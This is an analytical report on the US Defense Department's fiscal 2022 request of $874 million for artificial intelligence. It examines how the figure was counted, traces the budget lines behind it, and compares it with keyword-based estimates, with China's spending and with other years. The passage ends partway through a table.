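# The Pentagon's fiscal 2022 request of $874 million for artificial intelligence

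## What the Pentagon asked for in May 2021

On 28 May 2021 the US Department of Defense published its budget request for fiscal year 2022. It asked Congress for $715 billion, which by its own count included $874 million for artificial intelligence (AI). An outside count based on AI-related words in the budget documents came to about $10 billion.

The department's budget office gave the $874 million figure in two documents. The Department of Defense's *Overview* (2021), a long narrative guide to the request, covers AI in a single bullet point. It states that the department's AI efforts "now number more than 600, up about 50 percent over FY 2021", cites the growing importance of AI across its operations, and gives the amount in parentheses. The Department of Defense's *Defense Budget Overview* (2021), a set of briefing slides, has the same amount and count on one slide, which also states that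 the budget "maintains AI as a top technology modernization priority".

Neither document has a table of the programs behind the $874 million, and the overview book doesn't identify any of them. The book does itemize other requests in tables, such as $551.7 million for 60 Tomahawk missiles. It mentions AI in other places, including a sentence about support for small infantry units, but without dollar amounts.

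The count of efforts is hardly more informative. An increase of 50 percent to just over 600 implies roughly 400 the year before, but the department did not define an "effort", which could be a laboratory study or a large software program. The total is at least similar in scale to the 685 AI-related projects and budget lines in an inventory that the department's AI office had given Congress a month earlier. An average of about $1.5 million per effort is probably not worth computing, because the department gave the $874 million and the 600 efforts together without saying that the money was for those efforts. Ambrose (2021), in *FY22 Budget Request*, a summary for the American Institute of Physics, did interpret the money as support for them.

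The AI office was the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, or JAIC, which the department set up in 2018 to speed the adoption of AI across the armed forces. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that the JAIC's budget grew from $89 million in fiscal 2019 to $278.2 million in fiscal 2021, while its work shifted from building AI tools to helping other parts of the department build and buy them. In 2022 the department folded the JAIC into a new Chief Digital and AI Office.

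### The budget terms

The US government names a fiscal year (FY) for the calendar year in which it ends, so FY2022 ran from 1 October 2021 to 30 September 2022. The $874 million is a *request*, meaning the amount the administration asked Congress for. The *enacted* amount is what Congress then provides, and it can differ a good deal from the request.

The same request can be an increase over the previous year's request and a cut from the amount Congress enacted. For science and technology, the early part of military research, the department asked for $14.7 billion in FY2022. That was $615 million more than it had requested for FY2021 but $2.1 billion less than Congress had enacted for that year. Ambrose reported that Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin cited the increase when members of Congress asked about cuts. Ambrose compared the request with the enacted amount and described a 13 percent reduction.

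Congress provides defense money under broad headings called appropriation titles, and four of them account for nearly all of the FY2022 request:

- Operations and maintenance, $290.4 billion, pays for running the department day to day, including the running costs of offices.
- Military personnel, $167.3 billion, covers the pay and benefits of people in uniform.
- Procurement, $133.6 billion, buys equipment.
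- Research, development, test and evaluation (RDT&E), $112.0 billion, pays for developing technology.

Sargent (2022), in *Department of Defense Research, Development, Test, and Evaluation (RDT&E)*, a guide for congressional staff, lists eight RDT&E "budget activities", coded 6.1 to 6.8. The first three, which make up *science and technology* (S&T), are basic research ($2.3 billion requested), applied research ($5.5 billion) and advanced technology development ($6.9 billion). The later codes cover prototypes, full development of a system, management of test ranges and laboratories, upgrades to equipment already in service and, since FY2021, a group of software pilot programs.

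Each budget activity is divided into *program elements*, the units in which the department presents its research money. Sargent gives night vision technology and aviation survivability as examples. A program element usually contains several projects, and AI may be part of only one of them.

The budget has no appropriation title or budget activity for AI. A few program elements have AI in their names, but much of the AI work is funded under elements with other names. Somebody therefore had to decide what counted as AI and add it up, and the department published the total but not the criteria.

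### How large the figure is

The $874 million that the department attributed to AI was about 0.12 percent of its $715 billion request. It was equal to about 0.8 percent of the $111.964 billion requested for RDT&E.

The overview book lists AI alongside three other technologies, whose figures give a better sense of scale than the grand total does.

| Technology | FY2022 request | Share of $715 billion | What the department printed with the amount |
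|---|---|---|---|
| Hypersonic weapons | $3.8 billion | 0.53% | Army, Navy and Air Force weapons by name |
| Microelectronics | $2.3 billion | 0.32% | Three lines of effort, among them domestic chip production and purchases of older chips |
| Artificial intelligence | $874 million | 0.12% | A count of efforts |
| 5G wireless networks | $398 million | 0.06% | A description of what faster networks allow |

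AI comes third, with less than a quarter of the money for hypersonic weapons (missiles that fly at more than five times the speed of sound) and a little over twice the money for 5G. The four together come to about $7.4 billion, or 1 percent of the request, assuming no money is counted twice. The F-35 fighter alone accounted for $12.0 billion.

Outsiders can reconstruct the 5G total from the budget lines. Ambrose lists two 5G programs in the request, at $375 million and $23 million, which add up to the $398 million in the overview book. The AI total can't be reconstructed this way from what the department published that May.

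### Which part of the budget it belongs to

The 0.8 percent above compares the $874 million with the total for RDT&E. It is AI's share of RDT&E only if all of the $874 million is RDT&E money, and the sources disagree on which part of the budget the money belongs to.

In a 2022 report, the Government Accountability Office wrote that the department had requested $14.7 billion for science and technology programs, "including $874 million for the development of AI". If the AI money was part of that total, it would make up 5.9 percent of it, which sounds like a substantial commitment.

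The overview book does not support this. Its section on S&T ends with a table in which basic research, applied research and advanced technology development add up to the $14.7 billion. AI comes next, under the heading "Advanced Capability Enablers", with microelectronics, hypersonics and 5G. GAO took a phrase about the "rapidly growing importance of AI" from that later passage, so its auditors probably summarized the same two pages and combined the two sections.

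"Advanced Capability Enablers" does not settle the question either, because it is a label for a group of priorities, not a budget category. Some of the money under it is not for research. The hypersonics entry includes money to start buying an Air Force missile. The microelectronics entry includes purchases of older chips, and Ambrose found $885 million for microelectronic components in the Air Force's procurement budget.

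Other writers chose still other places. Ambrose put the enablers among the department's "later-stage" RDT&E programs, which would leave AI inside RDT&E but outside S&T. A trade magazine, in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Pentagon to spend $874 million on artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning* (2021), assigned AI mainly to a "$2.3 billion science and technology research budget". That is a slip, since $2.3 billion was the request for basic research only. (The number is an easy one to trip over. It was also the request for microelectronics, and, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2022 NDAA*, for the software pilot programs.)

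The best evidence against GAO's placement is a footnote to the same passage, which cites a JAIC official. According to the official, the AI totals for FY2021 and FY2022 combined the center's operating budget with some other spending on developing and buying AI, and did not cover everything the department spent on AI. Procurement is not part of S&T, and as far as the budget lines show, the JAIC wasn't either. Military & Aerospace Electronics found $10 million for the center under operational systems development (code 6.7) and $186.6 million under the software pilots (code 6.8). A year later, the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), whose budget carried the JAIC's research lines, still listed the center's program element under the seventh budget activity. If "operating budget" instead meant operations and maintenance money, that part of the total would fall outside RDT&E.

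The software pilots make research spending even harder to separate from other spending. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress allows the department to use money in code 6.8 for development, procurement, and operation and maintenance. Money formally classed as RDT&E may therefore pay to run a finished system.

Some AI work does belong to S&T. The overview book lists AI and machine learning among the fields that basic research supports, and a U.S. Senate hearing record lists an Army program element for basic research in AI and machine learning at $10.183 million. The same magazine report lists another $15 million for Army applied research and $909,000 for advanced technology. These three lines total $26 million, compared with almost $197 million in the JAIC's two research lines. It is not known whether the department counted the Army lines in its $874 million.

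The $715 billion request is the best base for a percentage. It covers every appropriation title, so it must include the AI money, and the AI spending that the department chose to report makes up 0.12 percent of it. It is safer to say that the AI figure equals about 0.8 percent of RDT&E than to call it a share of RDT&E. The 5.9 percent figure for S&T is best avoided, because much of the AI money almost certainly falls outside S&T.

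Ambrose puts the RDT&E total at $114 billion, while the department puts it at $112 billion. The totals probably differ because Congress funds a small part of military research under other titles, such as the Defense Health Program. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) puts that part at about 2 percent for FY2025, which is about the size of the gap. AI's share rounds to 0.8 percent with either total.

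### How officials and the press presented it

Officials described AI as a priority but said little about the amount. At the press conference on the day of release, Anne McAndrew, the acting comptroller, named AI as one of the advanced capability enablers, which she described as "innovations that vastly increase our military capabilities." In the Department of Defense's transcript, *FY2022 OUSDC Budget Rollout briefing* (2021), she never states the $874 million figure, and no reporter asks about it. The questions were about Afghanistan, the retirement of old equipment and the Pacific. The only other mention of AI came from Vice Admiral Ron Boxall of the Joint Staff, who listed it with hypersonics and 5G among the investments that retiring older systems was supposed to help pay for. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks made the same connection, according to an account on Joint Base San Antonio's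 website.

In June the new comptroller, Mike McCord, told the House Budget Committee that AI was among the technologies in the budget that addressed the challenge from China (Vergun, 2021, *DOD Officials Say Budget Request Reflects Reforms, Pacing Challenge of China*). In July Austin told a conference that the 600-odd efforts were "significantly more than just a year ago" and called AI one of the top technology priorities in the $112 billion research request, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. A listener could easily have mistaken the $112 billion for the AI request, which was $874 million.

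Press coverage varied more. The Washington Times (2021) wrote of "hundreds of billions of dollars for cutting-edge technologies" and listed AI first, ahead of space, cyber and combat vehicles. Even if that meant only $200 billion, the reported AI money would be less than half of 1 percent of it. FedScoop's *DOD asks for $112B in R&D funding in budget request* described the AI request more accurately, as "a slight boost" from the $841 million requested the previous year. The headline in Military & Aerospace Electronics gave the right amount but was wrong to use "to spend", because Congress had not yet acted on the request on 4 June 2021.

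## Tracing where the money went

The department does not appear to have published a breakdown of the $874 million, in May 2021 or since. In February 2022, GAO reported that the department couldn't identify its overall AI funding. The only way to trace the money is to find individual budget lines and add them up. Those lines account for between a quarter and a little over half of the $874 million, depending on whether one large program belongs in that total.

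Most of the lines come from the justification books and the R-1. In the justification books, each part of the department explains its request to Congress program by program. The R-1 is the master list of RDT&E lines.

### The JAIC and Project Maven

The largest AI line that the press reported in the request was $186.6 million for the JAIC, among the software pilot programs. There was some reason to doubt that this money was for the JAIC, because Project Maven, which develops software to identify objects in surveillance video, had its own line among the same pilots, under the name "Algorithmic Warfare Cross Functional Teams".

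The $186.639 million line for "Joint Artificial Intelligence" belongs to the JAIC. The Defense Information Systems Agency's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2022 Budget Estimates* (2021) list it under program element 0604532K, the number of the JAIC's existing research line. Maven has a different number, 0308588D8Z, and falls under the Office of the Secretary of Defense. *Pentagon seeks to add Joint AI Center developments, NGEN to software* (Doubleday, 2021) also attributes the money to the JAIC.

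The JAIC had two budget lines because the department was moving the center's money. In FY2021 the center had $137.1 million under operational systems development. For FY2022 the department left $10.0 million there and moved $106.4 million to the software pilots. The rest of the drop came from smaller cuts, including $4.0 million because the center was handing over two maintenance products, one of them a model of helicopter engine health.

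Together the two lines come to $196.7 million, 43 percent more than the year before, but the real growth was probably smaller. Only $106.4 million of the new line came from the old one, and the other $80.2 million most likely came from operations money. The software pilots can pay for operations, and about two-thirds of the Defense Information Systems Agency's $32.8 million pilot line for a command and control system was for operations and maintenance. The JAIC had such money to move, since its whole FY2021 budget was $278.2 million, about $141 million more than its research line.

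The center planned to spend the $10.0 million line, and presumably much of the larger one, on products such as tools for assessing disaster damage, reading medical images, preventing suicide and resolving unmatched financial transactions. It was also building the Joint Common Foundation, a platform on which other parts of the department could develop AI.

Maven's FY2022 request is harder to establish. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2020) lists a request of $250.1 million for FY2021 and projects $252.2 million for FY2022. A list of software pilots from the Naval Postgraduate School gives the same FY2021 amount. The projection is a reasonable stand-in, but it was made fifteen months before the actual request, under the previous administration.

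### Adding up the lines

The last two items are smaller. The Army asked for $26.1 million in three budget lines with AI in their names. Ambrose found $14 million for a new program at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to build a standard set of AI development tools and test ways of speeding up scientific discovery.

| Item | FY2022 amount | Share of $874 million | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| JAIC, software pilots | $186.6 million | 21% | Request |
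| JAIC, operational systems development | $10.0 million | 1% | Request |
| Army, three AI research lines | $26.1 million | 3% | Request |
| MIT Lincoln Laboratory program | $14.0 million | 2% | Request |
| **Subtotal** | **$236.8 million** | **27%** | |
| Project Maven | $252.2 million | 29% | Projection from February 2020 |
| **Total with Maven** | **$489.0 million** | **56%** | |
| Remainder | $385.0 million | 44% | |

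The 27 percent is the firmer figure, since it uses only amounts the department requested. But a line can appear in the budget without being counted in the $874 million. An official has confirmed only one component, the JAIC's operating budget, in the remark to GAO about what the AI totals covered. Maven is a likely component because it is large and prominent. The Army and Lincoln Laboratory items are plausible but too small to make much difference.

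The sum could also be too low or too high. It would be too low if the JAIC still received operations money outside the research budget. It would be too high if some of the military services' AI funding passed through the JAIC, because adding the services' lines to the center's would count that money twice. Military & Aerospace Electronics reported that much of the services' AI funding "filters through the JAIC".

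The March 2022 report that placed the $874 million within S&T also conflicts with a February GAO report that listed the two amounts separately.

The Navy, the Air Force and Special Operations Command all had AI work under way, but no AI budget line with a dollar amount has turned up for any of them, partly because the work belongs to programs with other names. A Navy official told GAO that the service was investing in AI to improve targeting for the Naval Strike Missile and the Mark 48 torpedo, and a search of budget titles for "artificial intelligence" would miss both. A single project can also get money from more than one program. According to an Army official, Scarlet Dragon, the Army's target recognition project, got roughly 70 percent of its money from Maven and the rest from a program called Tactical Radio Application Extension.

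The largest gap in tracing the money is at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research. On 13 July 2021, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin said the department would invest about $1.5 billion in DARPA's AI projects over the next five years, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. That averages about $300 million a year, or 8 to 9 percent of the $3.53 billion requested for the whole agency in FY2022.

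Austin didn't give a figure for FY2022 or connect the pledge to the $874 million, but the average is still a useful check. Adding that $300 million to the $489 million above gives $789 million, which would leave $85 million for all the Navy, Air Force and special operations work and everything else. That is very little for so many projects, so the department probably left out much of DARPA's AI work, much of the services', or some of both.

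Austin also mentioned the Artificial Intelligence and Data Acceleration initiative as one of the 600-odd projects. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks had described it in June as a plan to send teams within 90 days to every combatant command, the headquarters that run military operations (Vergun (2021), in *DOD Budget Request Focused on Innovations for Warfighter, Hicks Says*). The cost of sending teams is mostly salaries and travel, which operations money usually covers, so the initiative may have had no line in the research budget.

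### The AI inventory

The best guide to how the work was spread across the department is the number of projects rather than the amount spent. In December 2020 Congress raised concerns about poor coordination among the department's AI programs and gave the JAIC's director 120 days to list them all. Congress asked for each program's budget line, current and planned funding, and outside partners.

The JAIC delivered its inventory in April 2021. It had found 685 "project and line item accounts" that included AI, mainly by analyzing unclassified budget documents for research and procurement. The total included 135 activities that the department had already reported in its information technology budget for FY2021. GAO published the distribution:

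| Component | Funded through research and development | Funded through procurement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 209 | 23 | 232 |
| Navy | 176 | 39 | 215 |
| Other defense bodies | 117 | 8 | 125 |
| Air Force and Space Force | 74 | 6 | 80 |
| Marine Corps | 26 | 7 | 33 |
| **Total** | **602** | **83** | **685** |

Research and development accounts for 88 percent of the projects, which agrees with what officials told GAO about most of the department's AI still being in development. GAO also compared the project titles with the department's 88 major weapon systems and found clear matches for only 17. Most of the other projects were not yet tied to a particular system.

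The inventory doesn't give the cost of each project, although Congress had asked for funding figures. The official in charge explained that AI is usually one part of a program and that budget documents don't list its cost separately. The table therefore can't show which service spent the most on AI. The Army has about a third of the projects, yet its three named AI budget lines make up only 3 percent of the $874 million.

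The count depends on what the JAIC accepted as AI. It used three categories, "core AI", "AI enabled" and "AI enabling", but GAO left the definitions out of its public report because the department considered them sensitive. GAO surveyed 39 organizations across the department and found no consistent definition of AI or method of tracking it.

### The average per effort

The $874 million total and the count of efforts cover different sets of activities, so the average of about $1.46 million per effort is invalid and is not evidence that the department is running hundreds of small experiments.

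The $874 million includes the JAIC's operating budget, but the inventory doesn't. It leaves out activities funded through operations and maintenance, and JAIC officials gave GAO the center's overall operating budget as an example. If the "more than 600" efforts came from the inventory, as the similar size and timing suggest, dividing $874 million by 600 includes operating costs that don't belong to any of the listed projects. The inventory probably also includes projects whose AI spending the $874 million leaves out. It covers 83 procurement projects and hundreds of research projects, and the department never stated that it had counted the AI portion of each one in the total. If the 600 efforts came from some other list, nobody outside the department can tell how well that list matches the $874 million.

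Even if the sets matched, the average would be a poor description because a few items are so large. According to a JAIC official, the center committed roughly $50 million in FY2021 to Smart Sensor, a system that lets drones identify threats in their own video. That is about 34 times the supposed average. The Army's entire line for advanced AI technology was $909,000. Without the JAIC's two research lines and the projection for Maven, about $425 million would remain, and the average over 600 efforts would drop to about $710,000.

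### Whether the number of efforts rose by half

A 50 percent rise would mean the department had about 400 AI efforts a year earlier, but a November 2020 Congressional Research Service report reportedly already put the number of active AI projects at about 600. If that is right, the number grew little or not at all between then and May 2021, and the department must have calculated the rise from a lower count made another way.

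A change in method could explain this. In January 2021 the JAIC began a new process for identifying AI activities, which it described as an improvement on earlier lists by the center and the department's chief information officer. A more thorough search can find more projects even if none are new. The department did not state which earlier list it used for comparison, or whether it had recounted the earlier year with the new method.

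The money is another reason to doubt that the number of efforts really grew by half. The AI request rose 4 percent, from $841 million to $874 million, so the money per effort would have fallen by almost a third in one year. That is possible if the new efforts were small or their money was outside the reported figure, but a broader count seems the simpler explanation. Some real growth is still likely, though it can't be measured from these numbers.

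In October 2026 GAO reported that the department had 378 AI "use cases" as of February of that year. This total isn't comparable with the 685 projects of 2021, because a use case is a specific situation in which someone employs AI, while the 2021 inventory counted budget accounts. The 45 percent difference therefore doesn't show a decline in AI use, which the department was trying to speed up during this period.

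### What Congress enacted

The defense appropriations act for FY2022 became law on 15 March 2022, more than five months into the fiscal year. Congress approved or changed the individual budget lines that the department had added up to reach $874 million, rather than voting on the total.

Congress raised the Army's line for basic research in AI and machine learning from $10.2 million to $15.2 million, according to the tables accompanying the act (U.S. House of Representatives, 2022). It left the Army's other two AI lines unchanged, so the three together rose by 19 percent, to $31.1 million.

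That was a modest increase for that year. Congress raised the Army's science and technology budget from $2.69 billion to $4.33 billion, or 61 percent. Only $5 million of the additional $1.65 billion went to the lines with AI in their names. Some of the rest may have paid for AI under other headings, such as combat vehicle technology, which received large increases. *DOD Budget* (Thomas, 2022) reports that research funding across the whole department rose 11 percent from the previous year to a record $123 billion.

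The annual defense policy act authorized $36 million more for Maven than the Department of Defense had requested, the Congressional Research Service reported. An authorization sets a program's terms and recommends a level of funding, but the appropriations act provides the money, so the $36 million should not be added to an enacted total. The department's *Base for Reprogramming Actions* (2022) is the starting point for checking, line by line, what each program received, and it is the baseline from which the department measures later transfers between programs.

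### The inventory after 2021

The JAIC planned to add the missing funding information in a second phase, using a new database tool, and to meet Congress's remaining requirements by August 2022. GAO found that the plan lacked a full schedule. In March 2022, GAO publicly recommended that the department draw up a roadmap of all the steps needed to produce the inventory and its budget data, and the department agreed.

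GAO has since closed that recommendation as implemented. Officials first told GAO they would have a roadmap by the end of 2022, but the department took longer. After a White House executive order on AI in October 2023, the Office of Management and Budget asked the department for a plan to capture its AI investments. The department's response included a roadmap with milestones and estimated completion dates, and GAO accepted it. The department had also issued a memo on common AI terminology in September 2023, which led GAO to close a related recommendation.

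The Defense Department's reporting to the rest of the government had improved a little by then. GovWin's *AI R&D in the FY 2023 NITRD Budget Supplement* (2022), a market analysis, noted that the federal government's annual account of AI research spending included new reporting from the department. However, GAO closed the inventory recommendation on the basis of the roadmap, which is a plan for collecting the figures. It does not give the project-by-project costs that Congress requested in 2020.

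## Checking whether the figure was an undercount

The $874 million left out part of the department's AI spending. The best evidence comes from GAO, which wrote in March 2022 that the requests for FY2021 and FY2022 "do not reflect the total of DOD's AI investments". Its source was the JAIC official who had explained what the two totals covered. GAO did not say how much was missing. It wrote that the department was "investing billions of dollars" in AI, but gave no source or period, so the phrase is little help in estimating the gap.

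The figure can be called an undercount only if the department meant it as a total, which it never stated. But the department printed the amount in the overview book beside a count of all its AI efforts, with no warning that some spending was missing, so readers had good reason to take it as a total.

### Why a total was hard to produce

In April 2021 the JAIC, the office best placed to total the department's AI spending, told Congress that it couldn't do so because AI has no budget line of its own. It hoped to develop a process that would give "an accurate estimate of overall AI-related spending each year". The department published the $874 million figure a month later, apparently without such a process.

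Most military AI is part of a larger system. If a missile has software that recognizes ships, the money for that software is in the missile's budget, and separating it out would mean estimating how much of the engineering work was AI. The department's rules don't require that estimate. The department collects data on information technology spending, including AI, but its financial regulations exempt technology inside weapon systems, on the grounds that such spending is not readily identifiable in the budget.

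The definition of AI was another problem. The department's 2018 strategy defined it as the ability of machines "to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence", which is broad enough to cover an autopilot. Congress put a different definition into law for FY2021, based on systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals set by people. The department kept its own definition, which its offices applied inconsistently.

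The inventory's three categories (core AI, AI-enabled and AI-enabling) followed a recommendation by a national commission on AI. Their definitions aren't public, but judging by their names, core AI would be work on the technology itself, AI-enabled systems would use it (a drone that finds its own targets, for example), and AI-enabling work would supply what it depends on, such as data and computing power. The department has not stated which categories the $874 million covers, and a total for core AI alone could be far smaller than a total for all three.

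The JAIC left classified activities out of the inventory, as well as operations and maintenance, because nobody had fully converted the budget documents for either into machine-readable data. It could not estimate how many activities were missing. The department's AI strategies and plans did not supply the missing information either. GAO reviewed nine of them and found that none fully described the resources involved and four did not describe them at all.

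### How a keyword count reaches $10 billion

Outsiders have tried to get around these problems by searching the budget for AI-related words. Bloomberg Government, a subscription data service, searches the titles and descriptions of the lines in the department's research request and adds up the funding of every line that matches. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022), an annual collection of data about AI, published Bloomberg Government's total of $10.0 billion for FY2022. That is about 11 times the reported figure and 9 percent of the RDT&E request.

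The Navy had the largest share, at $1.86 billion, followed by the Army at $1.77 billion, the Office of the Secretary of Defense at $1.1 billion and the Air Force at $883 million. DARPA and other agencies made up the remaining $4.4 billion or so. By this method, the Air Force alone requested more for AI than the $874 million the department reported in total.

The five largest programs in the count for FY2021 show how the total gets so big.

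| Program | Organization | FY2021 funding | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid Capability Development and Maturation | Army | $257 million | Prototypes for military use |
| Counter Weapons of Mass Destruction Advanced Technology Development | Defense Threat Reduction Agency | $254 million | Technology to "deny, defeat and disrupt" such weapons |
| Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Teams (Project Maven) | Office of the Secretary of Defense | $230 million | Faster adoption of AI in military systems |
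| Joint Artificial Intelligence Center | Defense Information Systems Agency | $137 million | AI tools for many uses |
| High Performance Computing Modernization Program | Army | $96 million | Supercomputing |

These five programs alone received $974 million, more than the $841 million the department reported for all its AI that year. Maven and the JAIC, which are AI programs by any definition, received $367 million of that. The other $607 million went to programs with wider purposes. The supercomputing program serves many of the department's priorities, and AI is only one use for a supercomputer. Work against weapons of mass destruction may include software that learns to detect them, but it also needs sensors, chemistry and field tests. A keyword count cannot separate these costs, so it includes the whole program in the total.

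Stanford HAI cautioned next to the chart that the gap may come from different definitions. It gave the example of a cyber defense project whose staff, hardware and operations all count as AI, although the AI software is a small part. The publication also doesn't explain why its chart puts FY2021 funding at $9.26 billion across 500 programs, while its appendix puts 500 "budget activities" for that year at $5.9 billion.

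According to Bloomberg Government, the department spent $1.14 billion on AI-related contracts in FY2021, about an eighth of the $9.26 billion. The two amounts should differ because contracts don't cover work in the department's own laboratories. Like the $9.26 billion, the contract total also includes some non-AI work, though less of it. The largest defense contract in it, worth $70 million, was for vehicle prototypes and covered lighter materials and energy storage as well as autonomous driving.

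### How much the search words matter

Bloomberg Government published the search terms behind its FY2020 count, so that count is easier to check. In *Finding Artificial Intelligence Money in the Fiscal 2020 Budget*, Cornillie searched 6,664 budget activities for "artificial intelligence", "machine learning", "deep learning", "neural network" and "predictive analytics", and found 346 activities worth $4.0 billion. Adding "autonomy" and "autonomous" nearly doubled the total, to 678 activities worth more than $7.9 billion.

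The AI Index later put the FY2020 figure at $8.68 billion, again using Bloomberg Government data. Congress's changes to the request could explain some of the increase over $4.0 billion, but hardly all of it. A longer list of search words is the likelier explanation, and the list may well have included autonomy, since $8.68 billion is fairly close to the $7.9 billion. If so, the $10.0 billion for FY2022 covers both AI and autonomous systems.

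The descriptions can also change. The five-word search had found only $1.4 billion in the FY2019 request, so AI research appeared to have almost tripled in a year. Cornillie checked the 254 activities that continued from FY2019 and found that more than 70 had shown no recognizable AI component the year before. Some of those programs may have added machine learning. Others may have added only the words because AI was attracting money, a practice called "AI-washing".

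### CSET's three estimates

The most careful keyword count came from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, Konaev, Chahal and colleagues (2020) searched the FY2020 budget books of the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps and DARPA for about 100 AI-related terms and a separate list of autonomy terms. They counted only science and technology funding, so the count leaves out the JAIC and Maven.

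The researchers also used a smaller unit, the "components" that make up each project, and added up the money in three ways:

- The component estimate includes only the components whose descriptions match. It is probably too low, because some projects don't list costs by component.
- The program element estimate includes the full cost of every program element whose description matches. It picks up unrelated work inside those elements and misses AI work inside the others.
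- The maximum estimate starts with the matching program elements, then adds matching projects from the other program elements, and finally matching components from the other projects.

| Estimate for AI | FY2018–FY2020 combined | FY2020 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Component | $5.9 billion | No annual figure |
| Program element | $5.9 billion | $2.0 billion |
| Maximum | $11.6 billion | $4.1 billion |

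The middle column covers three years, so quoting $11.6 billion as annual spending overstates it about threefold. The two $5.9 billion totals match only by coincidence. The program element estimate for DARPA was about twice the component estimate ($3.1 billion versus $1.6 billion), while the one for the Navy was much lower ($1.4 billion versus $2.5 billion).

The error can be large. Konaev and colleagues classified an entire Air Force program element for university research as AI, at $1.15 billion over seven years, because its description mentions AI in a list with nanotechnology and sensor networks. None of its six components contained an AI term. The researchers described themselves as "moderately confident" in their estimates, warned that the figures could be too high or too low, and advised treating them as a guide to priorities more than as a measure of money.

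They also tabulated the department's plans for later years. For FY2022, these come to $2.1 billion by program element and $3.2 billion at the maximum. Those totals are 2.4 and 3.7 times the reported $874 million. The plans date from March 2019, and the maximum for later years is incomplete because component costs stop at FY2020.

CSET does not appear to have called the $874 million an undercount. Konaev and her colleagues published seven months before the request came out. In June 2021, CSET's newsletter described the money as "earmarked specifically for AI" and "a far cry from" the $8 billion that the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had recommended. CSET was commenting on how little the department wanted to spend, and took the figure at face value. GAO is the source to cite for the undercount.

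### The comparison with China

The choice of figure matters most when people compare the United States with China. In October 2021 CSET published *Harnessed Lightning*, a study of 343 AI-related equipment contracts from the Chinese military and state-owned defense companies. It estimated that the Chinese military spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, and possibly as much as $2.7 billion.

Both ends of that range are rough. For the low end, the researchers took AI's share of the public contracts in their sample, 1.9 percent, and applied it to an estimated equipment budget of $86 billion. But that share is based on the number of contracts, not their value, and the 205 AI contracts with known prices were worth only about $49 million in total. The high end, $2.7 billion, came from an earlier CSET estimate of the most that China could have spent on defense-related AI research in 2018.

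For the United States, the study cited $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion for AI in 2020, plus $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion for unmanned and autonomous systems. The low ends match the amounts the department had reported for FY2021, so the department's partial count became the lower limit for American spending. The high ends roughly match the FY2020 results in *Put Your Money Where Your Strategy Is* (Peltier 2020), which labeled 1,200 research programs by hand and trained a machine-learning model to sort the other 10,000 or so. CSET did not use its own estimate of $2.0 billion to $4.1 billion.

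| US figure | Amount | Compared with China's $1.6–2.7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Reported figure, FY2022 | $0.87 billion | China spends 1.8 to 3.1 times as much |
| CSET's range, AI only | $0.8–1.3 billion | China spends 1.2 to 3.4 times as much |
| CSET's range, AI plus autonomous systems | $2.5–4.8 billion | The US is probably ahead, but the ranges overlap |
| Bloomberg Government's count, FY2020 | $8.7 billion | The US spends 3.2 to 5.4 times as much |

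The third comparison is the fairest, because the search of Chinese contracts included words such as "autonomous" and "unmanned". It is still inexact, since the Chinese minimum is based on equipment purchases and the US amounts are mostly for research. CSET concluded that Chinese military investment in AI was "roughly equivalent" to that of the United States. The South China Morning Post wrote in *Chinese military may have an edge over US on artificial intelligence research* that Chinese spending "may be higher than America's". That is plausible if the US figure excludes autonomous systems, but unlikely if it includes them.

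### How large the undercount could be

People often cite another figure, $2.5 billion, as the real total. The Cipher Brief reported that the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2020) gave this as the proposed unclassified AI investment for FY2021, up from $600 million five years earlier. It may not be independent evidence, because the department's own figures for that year, $841 million for AI and $1.7 billion for autonomy, also add up to about $2.5 billion. If the number came from those figures, the only AI money it adds to the department's AI figure is whatever was counted under autonomy.

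The growth from $600 million is also doubtful, because it may come from comparing contract spending with a budget request. An earlier Congressional Research Service report, quoted in Acquisition Talk's *CRS report on artificial intelligence, China, and acquisition* (2019), described the $600 million as spending on AI contracts in FY2016.

Peltier's model put AI spending at $1.98 billion for FY2021, while the department reported $841 million. Peltier took the gap as a sign that the model was wrongly labeling some programs as AI. That was reasonable in March 2020, but it assumed that the department's figure was complete. GAO reported two years later that the figure was incomplete, so part of the gap is probably real AI spending.

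The budget books can be used to test whether the figure was an undercount without relying on GAO's official. Subtracting the JAIC's research lines and the projection for Maven from the $874 million leaves about $425 million for everything else. CSET's component estimate, which excludes both programs, averages almost $2.0 billion a year. If research in FY2022 was on a similar scale, the true total would exceed $874 million if more than about 22 percent of the component money was for AI. The components are the smallest items in the budget books, and each has an AI term in its description, so the real share is very likely higher.

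The $10.0 billion would measure AI spending alone only if nearly all the money in every matching program were for AI, and the supercomputing and counter-weapons programs show that it isn't. The figure also covers only the research budget, so it leaves out AI that the department pays for through procurement or operations. A total in the low billions fits the evidence best, though classified programs could raise it.

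## Comparing the figure with other years

The FY2022 request for AI was 3.9 percent above the FY2021 figure and 5.7 percent below the FY2020 figure. FedScoop called it a "slight boost," which was accurate only in comparison with FY2021. The reported figure then doubled by FY2024, though the department very probably changed what it counted in the meantime.

No single document has the whole series. Harper (2019), in *Pentagon Underinvesting in Artificial Intelligence*, reported the FY2020 amount, and GAO gives the next two. The Department of Defense published the FY2023 amount in that year's overview book. The FY2024 amount comes from DefenseScoop's *Pentagon requesting more than $3B for AI, JADC2* and the FY2025 amount from DefenseScoop's *Why the Pentagon didn’t request higher funding for AI in fiscal 2025* (2024). For FY2027 the best source is the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory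 Budget Overview* (2026). (The Department of War is the administration's new name for the Department of Defense.)

| Fiscal year | Request for AI | Change | Source | What it covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $927 million | | Harper | "AI efforts", not defined |
| 2021 | $841 million | −9.3% | GAO | JAIC operating budget and some other AI spending |
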